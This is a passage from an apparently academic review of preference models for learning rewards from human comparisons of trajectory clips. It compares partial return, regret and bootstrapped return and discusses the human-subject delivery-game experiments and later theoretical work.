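The two models make identical predictions in the case where partial return already measures good decisions: deterministic transitions, the same start state, and endings in terminal states. The last states then have a value of zero, and the value of the first state cancels:

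$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}_d(\sigma_1) = \big(V^*(s_0) - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big) - \big(V^*(s_0) - \Sigma_{\sigma_1} r\big) = \Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r.$$

Suppose two agents start 2 steps from the goal in the undiscounted corridor, and each clip lasts four steps. One agent walks straight to the goal and stays there without further penalty, for a partial return of −2 and a regret of 0. The other takes one step away before turning around, for a partial return of −4 and a regret of 2. The clips differ by 2 in both partial return and regret, so both models give the direct route a 0.88 probability of being preferred.

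The two models disagree if one agent starts 4 steps away and walks straight to the goal. Its partial return is −4, and the partial return model still gives the agent that started closer a 0.88 probability of being preferred. But neither agent has made a mistake, so the regret model gives 0.5. Short clips from the middle of a task usually violate at least one of the three conditions, so the choice of model matters most for them.

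### Whether raters recognize optimal behavior

A rater must be able to recognize good decisions to judge by regret. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that raters with less expertise are less likely to do so. A chess novice, for example, may mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder.

They reply that many algorithms for imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying people, similarly assume that human demonstrations are optimal, or optimal apart from some noise. Under the regret model, demonstrating an optimal segment amounts to ranking it at least as high as every other segment. This isn't true under the partial return model, because a suboptimal segment can have a higher sum of rewards than an optimal one.

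This reply shows only that the assumption is common, which does not make it true. People can often recognize good behavior that they could not produce, which makes rating easier than demonstrating. But rating is harder in another respect, because a demonstrator needs to know only one good way to do the task, while a rater may have to judge how bad a mistake was in a situation that no competent person would have got into.

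Knox and colleagues made the assumption difficult to meet in their experiment with people. They designed a delivery game in which players could easily spot bad behavior but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares. Regret still predicted the players' choices better than partial return did.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people approximate regret by quick intuition, so raters may not need to calculate it. The researchers taught some participants to compute regret in one game and then asked them to apply it in another. These participants reported more difficulty concentrating than others who had learned to add up rewards. Yet participants without such training chose more in line with regret than with partial return. This intuition depends on the rater's understanding of the task, and a rater who is mistaken about what an action leads to will compare it with the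 wrong alternative.

### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

The regret model also assumes that a rater ignores luck, which can be hard. In the gamble with a prize of 11, the model implies that she should prefer a clip in which the agent gambles and loses 10 to one in which it plays safe and loses nothing, because gambling was the better decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

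Psychologists have studied this as outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision higher because it turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey with 692 participants instead of 20. Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. All of them then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

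The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The patient's received 1.76 and 0.90. The risks were the same in every version, so a rater who judged by regret would have given the same rating each time. The minority of participants who said that outcomes should not count also showed the bias. Participants gave an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked whether one should take the outcome into account, so many people who let luck affect their judgment would apparently defend doing so.

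This is evidence against the regret model in tasks that involve chance, but it may overstate the problem for comparisons of clips. Each of these participants saw only one outcome. In the 1988 experiment, the same people judged both outcomes, and some gave equal ratings because they remembered their earlier answer. The bias appeared smaller there, although the two studies measured its size differently. A rater who sees a winning and a losing lottery ticket side by side may also notice that the decisions were identical. She could still prefer the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that regret does not universally describe human preferences.

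### An earlier idea: praise relative to the learner's habits

Researchers had already used advantages to model another kind of feedback, in which a person rewards or punishes an agent while it acts. TAMER, an influential method for learning from such feedback, assumes that the feedback depends only on the action and the state. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued that it also depends on how the agent has been behaving.

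In one experiment, people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats). In both of its first two runs, the dog crossed the green squares (bad), took a detour around them (alright) or took the shortest permitted path (good), depending on the trainer's group. In the third run every dog took the detour, so all trainers saw the same first step.

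| Behavior in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Trainers praised the detour on average if the dog had been crossing the green squares, and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage under the learner's current policy,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

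Unlike the optimal advantage, this quantity can be positive. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent behaves optimally afterwards. If the agent has always chosen the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of $5 - 0 = 5$ and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to choose the best action, that advantage falls to $5 - 10 = -5$ and the middle action deserves blame. Its optimal advantage is −5 in both cases. The model also predicts that praise fades as a good action becomes a habit, because the action's advantage approaches zero. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback over time, though fatigue could also explain this.

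The learning algorithm that follows from this model is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the advantage of each action and make the action more or less likely accordingly. COACH uses the trainer's feedback $f$ in place of that estimate and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\, f,$$

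where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change improves. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) keeps the same substitution but limits the feedback to −1, 0 or 1, so it indicates only the direction of the change. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also applies feedback to earlier actions. The proof uses the fact that the advantages of a policy's own actions average zero, so feedback on later steps does not bias the update.

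Neither kind of advantage fully explains the dog experiment. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero under its current policy, but trainers punished it more than any other dog. The optimal advantage explains that punishment, since the detour is never the best route, but not the praise that the formerly bad dogs received. Trainers seem to have held the dogs to an absolute standard while rewarding improvement.

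Rewarding improvement may matter less when a rater compares two clips. If both start in the same state, the learner's usual performance $V^\pi(s)$ cancels out, and its habits affect the comparison only through what it would do after the clips end. A rater who has watched the learner for a while can guess what that would be, whereas judging by regret requires her to imagine optimal play she may never have seen.

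## Anticipated outcomes and progress toward a goal

A rater can judge a clip by where the agent ends up and how things are likely to go from there, without grading each decision. Similarly, a soccer fan can see that her team is close to scoring without knowing whether every pass was the best one available. Two preference models describe these judgments. Both add an estimate of future reward to the reward inside the clip, and one also subtracts the value of the starting position to measure progress.

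### Progress and position

The model that measures progress uses the change in expected return,

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_{|\sigma|}) - V^*(s_0).$$

This is the deterministic regret formula with its sign reversed, so it differs from negated regret only when chance affects the outcome. A lucky outcome can then make it positive, as with the winning lottery ticket.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery vehicle. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives 50. If the vehicle enters a tunnel, it comes out of a tunnel chosen at random. One of the exits has a sheep on it, and coming out there gives −50 and ends the episode. They compare a clip that ends in the best outcome with a clip that shows the best decisions. The first is better when judged by change in expected return, and the second is better when judged by regret.

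The other model uses the bootstrapped return,

$$B(\sigma) = \Sigma_\sigma r + V(s_{|\sigma|}).$$

$V$ has no asterisk because it is the rater's own estimate, which may be wrong and need not assume that the agent will act optimally. Reinforcement learning textbooks call the same quantity the N-step return.

A rater who knows the corridor and expects the agent to walk straight to the goal after the clip would score the three segments as follows:

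| Segment | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state | Bootstrapped return | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −5 | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Y | −5 | −2 | −7 | −9 | −4 |
| Z | −9 | −2 | −7 | −9 | 0 |

The two models disagree about Y and Z because only the change in expected return subtracts the value of the first state. In both segments the agent has a return of −2 and still has seven steps to go, so a rater who judges by bootstrapped return is indifferent. A rater who judges by the change in expected return prefers Z, as would a rater who judges by regret, because the agent in Z started farther from the goal. Between X and Z, the rater who judges by the change in expected return is indifferent, while the rater who judges by bootstrapped return chooses X with a probability of 0.98 because X ends closer to the goal.

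If two segments start in the same state, the value of that state cancels and the models agree, provided that the rater's estimates match the optimal values. An experiment that always starts both segments in the same state therefore cannot show whether raters account for the starting position. If two segments end in the same state, the value of the end state cancels and bootstrapped return reduces to partial return.

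Knox and colleagues treat these statistics as weighted sums of the first state's value, the partial return and the last state's value. The weights (−1, 1, 1) give the change in expected return, (0, 1, 1) give bootstrapped return with optimal values, and (0, 1, 0) give partial return. Intermediate weights can describe a rater who makes only some allowance for a bad start.

### A rater with the wrong map

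Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed bootstrapped return as a preference model to learn from raters who misunderstand the environment. In their main example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. She may or may not believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

Suppose the grid is a row of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with the treasure in cell 9 and the robot in cell 1. Each step gives a reward of −1. The robot takes one step left to cell 0 in clip A, and two steps right to cell 3 in clip B. The reward for the treasure adds the same amount to both clips, so the table doesn't include it.

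| Score | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, if the rater knows that the row has walls | −1 − 9 = −10 | −2 − 6 = −8 |
| Bootstrapped return, if she believes that the row wraps around | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 |

Partial return favors A whatever the rater believes. With bootstrapped return, two raters who want the same thing can prefer different options because their beliefs differ. A rater who knows about the walls chooses B with a probability of 0.88, and one who believes in the wrap-around chooses A with a probability of 0.98.

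Suppose the row has walls, but the rater believes it wraps around and judges by regret, so she regards a step to the left as optimal. A program that fits the regret model to her choices computes advantages on the true map and assumes she knows that map. On the true map, a step to the left leads to a dead end, so the program can make it optimal only by placing a large reward at the left end. The inferred reward therefore represents her mistake about the route as a preference for being at the left end, and a robot trained on it walks to cell 0 and keeps pushing against the wall.

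Marklund and Van Roy's main objection to regret is that it requires raters to have correct beliefs. They consider this too much to expect in many applications, since one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well themselves.

Under the bootstrapped model, the program uses the rater's choices to estimate the reward function $r$ and the value $V$ separately, so it can attribute her choice of A to a high $V$ for cell 0 without changing $r$. The designers then discard $V$, and the robot uses $r$ to plan its route on the true map. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess. A rater may often choose clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but she wants the queen only because she expects the capture to help win the game. The capture should therefore raise the value of the resulting position without earning any reward itself.

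Another possible remedy is to model the rater's beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy mention a 2020 paper by Gong and Zhang, who had people rate trajectories instead of comparing them. Gong and Zhang assumed that a rating depends on how far the trajectory departs from what the rater thinks is optimal, and they allowed for her possible misconceptions. The objection therefore applies to regret models that assume the rater's beliefs are correct. Without that assumption, the program has to estimate her beliefs as well as her reward function.

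### From clips to whole futures

Marklund and Van Roy also prove that, under two axioms, the reward function recovered in this way is the right one. In their account, a designer needs to know how the rater ranks lotteries over infinite futures, because a policy produces such a lottery. Nobody can compare infinite futures directly, so the designer instead collects preferences between clips of finite length.

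The first axiom requires that some reward function express the rater's preferences over infinite futures. She prefers the lottery with the higher expected return as the discount factor approaches 1. In effect, she chooses the future with the higher long-run average reward per step, and if the averages are equal, she chooses the one with larger temporary gains.

Under the second axiom, the rater assumes the same policy and transition probabilities when she imagines what happens after any clip, and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines for it. Her assumptions may be false, but under them the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state must not depend on where it starts.

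If both axioms hold, the alignment theorem states two things. Some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips through their bootstrapped returns. And in any pair that does so, $r$ also expresses her preferences over infinite futures. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Because the starting point has no lasting effect in the rater's picture, she imagines the same long-run average reward $\bar r$ after every clip. Averages cannot decide between two clips, so only temporary differences count.
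2. Subtract $\bar r$ from every reward. The expected total over the infinite future is now finite. It splits into the sum inside the clip and an amount that depends only on the last state, which is a bootstrapped return with $r - \bar r$ as the reward and that amount as $V$.
3. Suppose that a different pair $(r', V')$ fits the same preferences. Among clips that end in the same state, $V$ and $V'$ cancel, so $r$ and $r'$ must rank the sums of rewards in the same order.
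4. Rescale both reward functions so that the best combination of state and action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Suppose some other combination scores 0.7 under $r$ and 0.5 under $r'$. Compare a long clip that repeats it with an equally long clip that contains the best combination 60 percent of the time and the worst 40 percent. The repetition wins under $r$ and loses under $r'$, which contradicts step 3. The rescaled functions must therefore be identical.
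5. It follows that $r'$ differs from $r$ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Neither affects the ranking of infinite futures.

The rater's beliefs affect only $V$ and the constant $\bar r$, so two people with the same goals but different beliefs lead to equivalent reward functions. The constant doesn't change the best policy if the task never ends. If the task stops at a goal, the program has to treat the goal as a state with its own reward, because a constant added only to the steps before the goal could reverse the best policy, as it did in the corridor.

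### Fitting reward and value together

Real choices are noisy, so Marklund and Van Roy put bootstrapped return into the logistic rule and minimize the usual cross-entropy loss. Neural networks can estimate $r$ and $V$, but in a small task two tables are enough, with one entry per state-action pair for $r$ and one per state for $V$. This takes less computation than exact regret because the program fits $V$ to the choices like any other parameter.

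The method was tested on a five-by-five grid, where a robot should reach the top right corner and stay there. That corner gave a reward of 1 per step, and every other cell gave 0. Two simulated raters shared this goal. One knew the robot could not pass through walls, while the other believed the grid wrapped around. Both expected the robot to get one step closer to the goal 90 percent of the time and otherwise stay put.

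The two raters' estimates of the future differed widely. Each expected the robot to end up at the goal, so the imagined average reward was 1, and the reward for each step spent elsewhere was 1 below that average. The bottom left corner is eight steps from the goal on the true map and two on the wrap-around map. Allowing for the delays, the value of that corner is about −8.9 for the rater who knew about the walls and −2.2 for the one who did not.

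The raters compared random walks of length three. To make learning harder, the researchers removed all pairs of walks that ended in the same state. After about 15,000 comparisons, the root mean squared error of the learned reward had fallen to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method recovered the same reward function from both raters.

For a grid of 25 cells, 15,000 answers is a lot. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person would need between 12 and 21 hours. But a table learns each cell separately, while a neural network can generalize from one state to similar ones, so we can infer little from this number about larger tasks.

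The researchers also multiplied the values of the rater who knew about the walls by 2, 4 and 8, which slowed learning considerably. When the last state matters much more than anything inside the clip, choices contain little information about rewards. Showing pairs that ended in the same state removed the problem because the values then cancel, and it helped most when the values were largest.

### What the separation depends on

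A program can distinguish reward from anticipated reward because $V$ counts only for the last state of a clip, while $r$ counts wherever it occurs. Suppose the rater likes cell 0 only because she thinks it is next to the treasure. If the robot visits cell 0 and then walks away, the visit adds nothing to the clip's score. If she wanted the robot to be in cell 0 for its own sake, the visit would raise the score. To distinguish the two cases, the program needs clips that end in a state as well as clips that pass through it.

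One-step clips can't supply this contrast if rewards may depend on actions and the result of each action is certain. A step left from cell 1 always ends in cell 0, so a reward for the step and a high value for the cell explain the choices equally well. Marklund and Van Roy avoided this problem in their simulations by making the reward depend only on the state. Their proof assumes much richer data, with clips of unlimited length, some of which jump between states in ways that no real environment would allow.

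Taken literally, the second axiom excludes a rater who judges by partial return, because she doesn't imagine any future. Marklund and Van Roy include her by adding a fictitious state with no reward and supposing that she imagines the agent moving there after every clip. Partial return is then the special case of bootstrapped return in which $V$ is zero everywhere, so a program that fits bootstrapped return can still learn from her choices.

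The condition on the imagined future is more restrictive, because it requires the rater to believe that nothing in a clip permanently affects where the agent spends its time. A person who watches a car hit a wall may think that the car will stay wrecked. She then imagines different long-run futures for that clip and one that ends on an open road. If the wreck gives less reward at every later step, the undiscounted difference grows without limit, and no finite $V$ can represent it. People probably assign a crash a large but finite penalty, which fits the formula but isn't covered by the theorem's account of where $V$ comes from. Irreversible mistakes are among the things a designer would most like to learn about from raters.

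The rater's beliefs must also stay fixed. If, halfway through the session, she watches the robot bump into the left wall and stay there, she may stop believing in the wrap-around. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modeling a rater who is uncertain about the environment and learns from the clips, but they leave this for later work.

The protection against false beliefs also depends on how raters choose. If a rater judges by regret on a false map, a program that fits bootstrapped return also learns the wrong rewards. It can match her choices perfectly by setting $V$ to zero and taking her mistaken advantages as rewards, which again sends the robot into the left wall. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge this. Their model therefore solves the problem of false beliefs only for people who judge by adding what they expect to follow to what they saw.

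They offer no human data showing that people do this. Programs that follow the bootstrapped formula made all the choices in their simulations. They cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards reflected anticipated reward as support from practice, but that effect also appeared when the labels came from a program that did not look ahead.

Knox and colleagues tried bootstrapped return with optimal values on human comparisons from their delivery game. They thought it plausible that raters would ignore the value of the first state. Learning with regret worked as well or better. This is some evidence against the version with optimal values, but a version that fits the raters' own estimates might have done better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return out of their experiments with people.

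### Whose future the rater imagines

Later papers have changed what $V$ stands for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) keeps the formula but uses optimal values for $V$. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, instead assume that the rater anticipates how the agent she is watching will continue. They argue that she may not know the best policy for a complicated task but can extrapolate from the behavior she sees.

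The difference can be large. Suppose an agent in the corridor always walks away from the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent gets a reward of −1 per step forever, so every position is worth −10 under its own policy. Under optimal behavior, a position seven steps from the goal is worth about −5.2. A rater who expects the agent to keep retreating should therefore judge a clip that ends there more harshly than a rater who expects it to turn around.

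For a clip of $L$ states and actions, Assmus and colleagues use the statistic

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_L, a_L) + \xi\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clips and $\xi$ is the rater's error in forecasting, which never exceeds $\nu$ in size. This leads to a trade-off in the length of clips. If raters watch $N$ steps in total and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

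$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu .$$

Longer clips reduce the second term, because more of the score comes from what the rater saw and less from her forecast. They also leave fewer clips to compare, which increases the first term. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a clip of length 5 retains 96 percent of the forecasting error and a clip of length 50 retains 61 percent.

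In a simulated running task, Assmus and colleagues tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 with six limits on how many steps the rater could watch. The best length rose with the limit, as the formula predicts. Their rater was again a program. It calculated the future reward from the rest of the recording and answered each question 50 times, so it forecast far better than a person could. The experiment supports the reasoning about clip length but does not test whether people anticipate the future of the policy they are watching.

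The four statistics require different things of a rater:

| Statistic | Reward | Beliefs about the future | Knowledge of optimal behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | What each step in the clip is worth to her | None | None |
| Regret | What each step is worth, in the clip and after it | What each action is likely to lead to | How far each action falls short of the best one available |
| Change in expected return | What each step is worth, in the clip and after it | What can follow the first state and the last state | How much an optimal agent would collect from each of those two states |
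| Bootstrapped return | What each step in the clip is worth to her | What she expects to follow the last state, correctly or not | None |

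## Experiments on which model predicts human choices

To test these statistics on people, researchers need a task whose reward function they know. Otherwise they cannot compute a clip's partial return or regret, or tell a wrong preference model from a wrong guess about the reward. In 2022, Knox and colleagues invented a game, taught people its rewards and asked them to compare clips of it. Most of the human evidence for choosing between partial return and regret comes from that study.

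### The delivery game

A van drives around a grid of ten by ten squares, one square at a time, and tries to reach a destination. Its rewards are as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Driving on a white road | −1 |
| Driving on a brick road | −2 |
| Entering a square with a coin | +1, added to the cost of the road |
| Entering a square with a roadblock | −1, added to the cost of the road |
| Reaching the destination | +50, and the episode ends |
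| Hitting a sheep | −50, and the episode ends |

If the van drives into a house or the edge of the map, it stays where it is and still pays for the road. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, but a coin at most cancels the cost of a white road, so the van cannot make money by circling. The best plan from every square ends at the destination.

Partial return and regret can easily rank two clips differently in this game. Suppose the best route from some square leads over a coin. In one clip, the van drives onto the coin, back off it and onto it again, for rewards of 0, −1 and 0. In another, a van takes three steps along the best route on a plain white road, for a total of −3. The first clip's partial return is higher by 2, so the partial return model gives it a 0.88 probability of being preferred. But the first van lost 1 point of reward by wasting two moves, while the second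 made no mistake, so the regret model gives the first clip a probability of only 0.27.

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The instructions gave every reward in US dollars and described the goal as getting the best financial outcome for the van, without using the words "reward" or "return". Between instructions, people drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and they finished with two rounds on the map used in the experiment. The dollar amounts were only a way to explain the game, since everyone received a flat $5.

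This teaching gave the researchers a known reward function, but it meant that they observed how people turn a newly learned reward into choices, which may differ from how people express their own wishes. The participants had also played whole rounds and knew that the van's total profit mattered, so they may have been inclined to think beyond the end of a clip. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues had told their raters to consider only what they saw in the clip.

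Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. They could choose the left segment, the right segment, "same", or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers.

### Who and what the dataset leaves out

After the comparisons, participants answered seven questions about the game, such as whether running into a roadblock is ever a good choice. Knox and colleagues removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7, a threshold they chose after looking at the distribution of scores. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip where the van hit a sheep to one where it did not. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people, about a third of the participants.

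Such strict filtering makes sense for this question, because a person who misunderstood the game would have been choosing by different rewards. It also means the results describe attentive people who understood the task. Projects that hire many raters can't count on having such people, especially when there are no known right answers to quiz them on.

The choice of pairs also affects the results. The researchers listed every possible three-step segment and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sorted these by how much the two segments differed in partial return and in the change in state value, and sampled from selected combinations. They deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret favor different segments. This makes the test more sensitive, but we can't infer from the gap between the models in this dataset how often they would disagree on clips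 from an ordinary training run.

The first round of data collection produced 1,437 of the 1,812 preferences. When Knox and colleagues tried to learn rewards from these alone, the partial return model did very badly, so they collected more data solely to help it. Some of the new pairs matched a segment that ended the episode with one that did not. Others paired a segment that reached an end with a copy shifted one or two steps earlier, so that the van finished sooner and spent the remaining time in the finished state. These early-ending segments help the partial return model learn that an extra step costs money. Knox and colleagues attribute 311 preferences to this second round, which leaves 64 unexplained.

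### How well each statistic predicted the choices

The simplest test compares choices across pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. If people judged only by partial return, they would choose the first segment equally often in all of these pairs, apart from noise, regardless of the values of the squares where the van starts and ends.

Knox and colleagues looked at pairs in which the first segment's partial return was lower by exactly 1 or exactly 2. Few other differences had enough data for the test. In both groups, people were more likely to choose a segment the more it improved the van's position. The rank correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly, was at least 0.3. A correlation that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

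The second test measured how much probability each model gives to the choices people made. Knox and colleagues gave both models the true rewards and fitted only a scale factor, which has the same effect as the rationality parameter $\beta$. They computed the cross-entropy loss using ten-fold cross-validation. They also tested a more flexible model, logistic-linear, which puts separate weights on the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state.

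A loss $L$ is easier to interpret as a probability. The quantity $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the actual choices. The last column below gives the confidence of a hypothetical forecaster with the same loss. This forecaster favors one segment in every comparison, always with the same confidence, and is right exactly as often as that confidence implies.

| Model | Test loss | Average probability of the actual choice | Equivalent forecaster |
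|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50.0% | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 53.8% | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% | 74% |
| Logistic-linear | 0.548 | 57.8% | 76% |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. A perfect model would have a loss of 0, while partial return lowered the loss by about 11 percent compared with guessing, and regret lowered it by 17 percent.

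Small differences per choice add up over a large dataset. Regret's average advantage of 0.047 per choice, multiplied by 1,812 choices, comes to about 85. If all the choices were independent, the full set of answers would be about $10^{37}$ times as probable under the regret model as under the partial return model. This overstates the evidence, because 50 people gave about 36 answers each and answers from the same person tend to be alike. Still, the data can be strong evidence for regret over partial return even though regret leaves most of the variation unexplained.

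Some of that variation may be impossible to predict. When a person answers "same", even the best prediction, 0.5 for each segment, has a loss of 0.693. If a tenth of the answers were ties, they would add at least about 0.07 to the average loss. People also disagree with one another, and the dataset has only about 1.5 answers for each of its 1,245 distinct pairs, too few to measure that disagreement well, so it is hard to say how much a better statistic could improve on regret. Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model, including theirs.

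### Half credit for a difficult start

The weights of the logistic-linear model indicate where people departed from regret. Divided by the largest weight, they compare with the other models as follows:

| Model | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, with optimal values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, without chance | −1 | 1 | 1 |
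| Fitted to people | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the end position almost the same weight as the reward inside the clip, but they gave the starting position only about half the weight that regret requires. The fitted weights are much closer to regret than to partial return. They are also about midway between regret and bootstrapped return, though Knox and colleagues do not make that comparison. Their table of losses omits bootstrapped return, so we cannot tell whether it or regret would have predicted the choices better.

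The fitted weights can be applied to the corridor without rescaling, because a step there has a reward of −1, as on a white road. Before division, the weights are −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, which give scores of −0.74 for X, −1.30 for Z and −2.02 for Y. Someone who judged the corridor as these people judged the delivery game would choose X over Z 64 percent of the time, Z over Y 67 percent of the time, and X over Y 78 percent of the time. She would penalize Y for walking away from the goal, but she would also prefer X to Z because X ends closer to the goal, even though neither agent makes a mistake.

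Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance that a person answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a fixed rate of 10 percent. They fitted the rate to the data and were surprised that adding it did not improve any of the three models. The filtering may be part of the reason, since it had removed anyone who made the most obvious mistake, preferring a collision with a sheep.

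### Rewards learned from the answers

A model that predicts choices better does not necessarily recover a better reward function, though one would expect it to. Knox and colleagues tested whether it does by hiding the true rewards from the learning program and giving it only people's answers. The program fitted six reward weights under each preference model and then computed the best policy for the learned rewards. The researchers scored that policy by the true rewards, on a scale where 0 is as good as driving at random and 1 is optimal, and called scores above 0.9 near-optimal.

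To see how much data each model needs, they split the 1,812 preferences at random into equal parts and learned a separate reward function from each part.

| Parts | Preferences in each, about | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.076 |
| 50 | 36 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.003 |
| 20 | 91 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.007 |
| 10 | 181 | Both always near-optimal | 0.028 |
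| 5 | 362 | Both always near-optimal | 0.043 |

The *p*-values come from comparing the scores themselves, so they can be low even when both models always pass the threshold. In those cases the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With the data split into two parts, or all together, both models were again near-optimal.

So about 180 answers were enough for either model in this game. One plausible reason is that a good route depends mostly on a few important facts, such as that the destination is good, sheep are bad and driving costs something. Either model can get these right while predicting many individual choices wrongly.

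However, the partial return model succeeded only with the second round of data. When trained on all 1,437 first-round preferences, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random. Removing only the pairs with segments that ended early produced the same two scores. A van that never stops driving would get a score like −12.7, which suggests that the undetermined constant had made the learned reward for each step positive.

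Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true rewards, in case the good results on one map came from a lucky layout. The partial return and regret models performed about equally well when learning from about 18, 181, 906 or all 1,812 preferences, and regret did better at the sizes in between. With about 91 or 362 preferences, partial return failed to reach near-optimal performance roughly twice as often as regret.

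The logistic-linear model had the lowest loss, but the rewards learned with it were no better than those learned with regret, and in some cases worse. When the rewards are known, a more flexible model can predict choices better by fitting people's habits more closely, but that doesn't necessarily make it better at recovering unknown rewards.

The regret model may also have had an advantage in how its program approximated regret. The program estimated state values using about 70 driving policies prepared in advance. Knox and colleagues created these policies from random rewards, drawn from a list of nine numbers that included all the true rewards. To make the problem harder, they removed every policy that was optimal under the true rewards. But the remaining policies may still have been more useful than those a designer could prepare without knowing the size of the rewards.

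### Decisions, outcomes or distance

Each move in the delivery game has only one possible result, so someone who grades each decision would give the same answers as someone who compares the van's prospects before and after the clip. Regret's success in this game therefore does not show that people judge decisions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count the 2022 result in favor of both regret and the change in expected return.

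A third possibility is that people used a shortcut and judged by whether the van got closer to the destination. A square's value depends largely on its distance from the destination, so this shortcut would often lead to the same choices as regret. People are more likely to have used it because the best route is hard to work out from most squares. A map on which the best route first leads away from the destination would help to show whether people used distance or regret. If they used distance, they should wrongly judge the first steps of that route to be bad.

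In later experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, untrained participants' choices also leaned toward regret. This is useful support, but it comes from some of the same researchers and the same kind of game. Both segments in those experiments also start in the same state, so the results cannot confirm that people make only half the allowance for a difficult start.

Few other groups appear to have compared these models on human choices, and possibly none has repeated the comparison on a different kind of task. Later papers often rely on the 2022 result without collecting new evidence. Assmus and colleagues, for example, cite it as a challenge to partial return and place their own model between partial return and regret, but a program made the choices in their experiments. For robots and cars, the usual obstacle is the lack of a known reward function. Researchers can ask people which of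 two driving clips they prefer, but they can't compute partial return or regret without an agreed penalty for a delay or a near miss.

### Driving clips and beliefs about the car

Even when the rewards are unknown, an experiment can change something that shouldn't affect choices under a given model and check whether people's choices change. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) did this with clips of a self-driving car in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Two of them, Knox and Scott Niekum, had also worked on the delivery study.

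Their hypothesis is that people judge an action by what they expect this particular agent to do next. The formula is the regret model with one change. It replaces the optimal advantage $A^*$ by $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}$, the advantage under the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow after training:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t).$$

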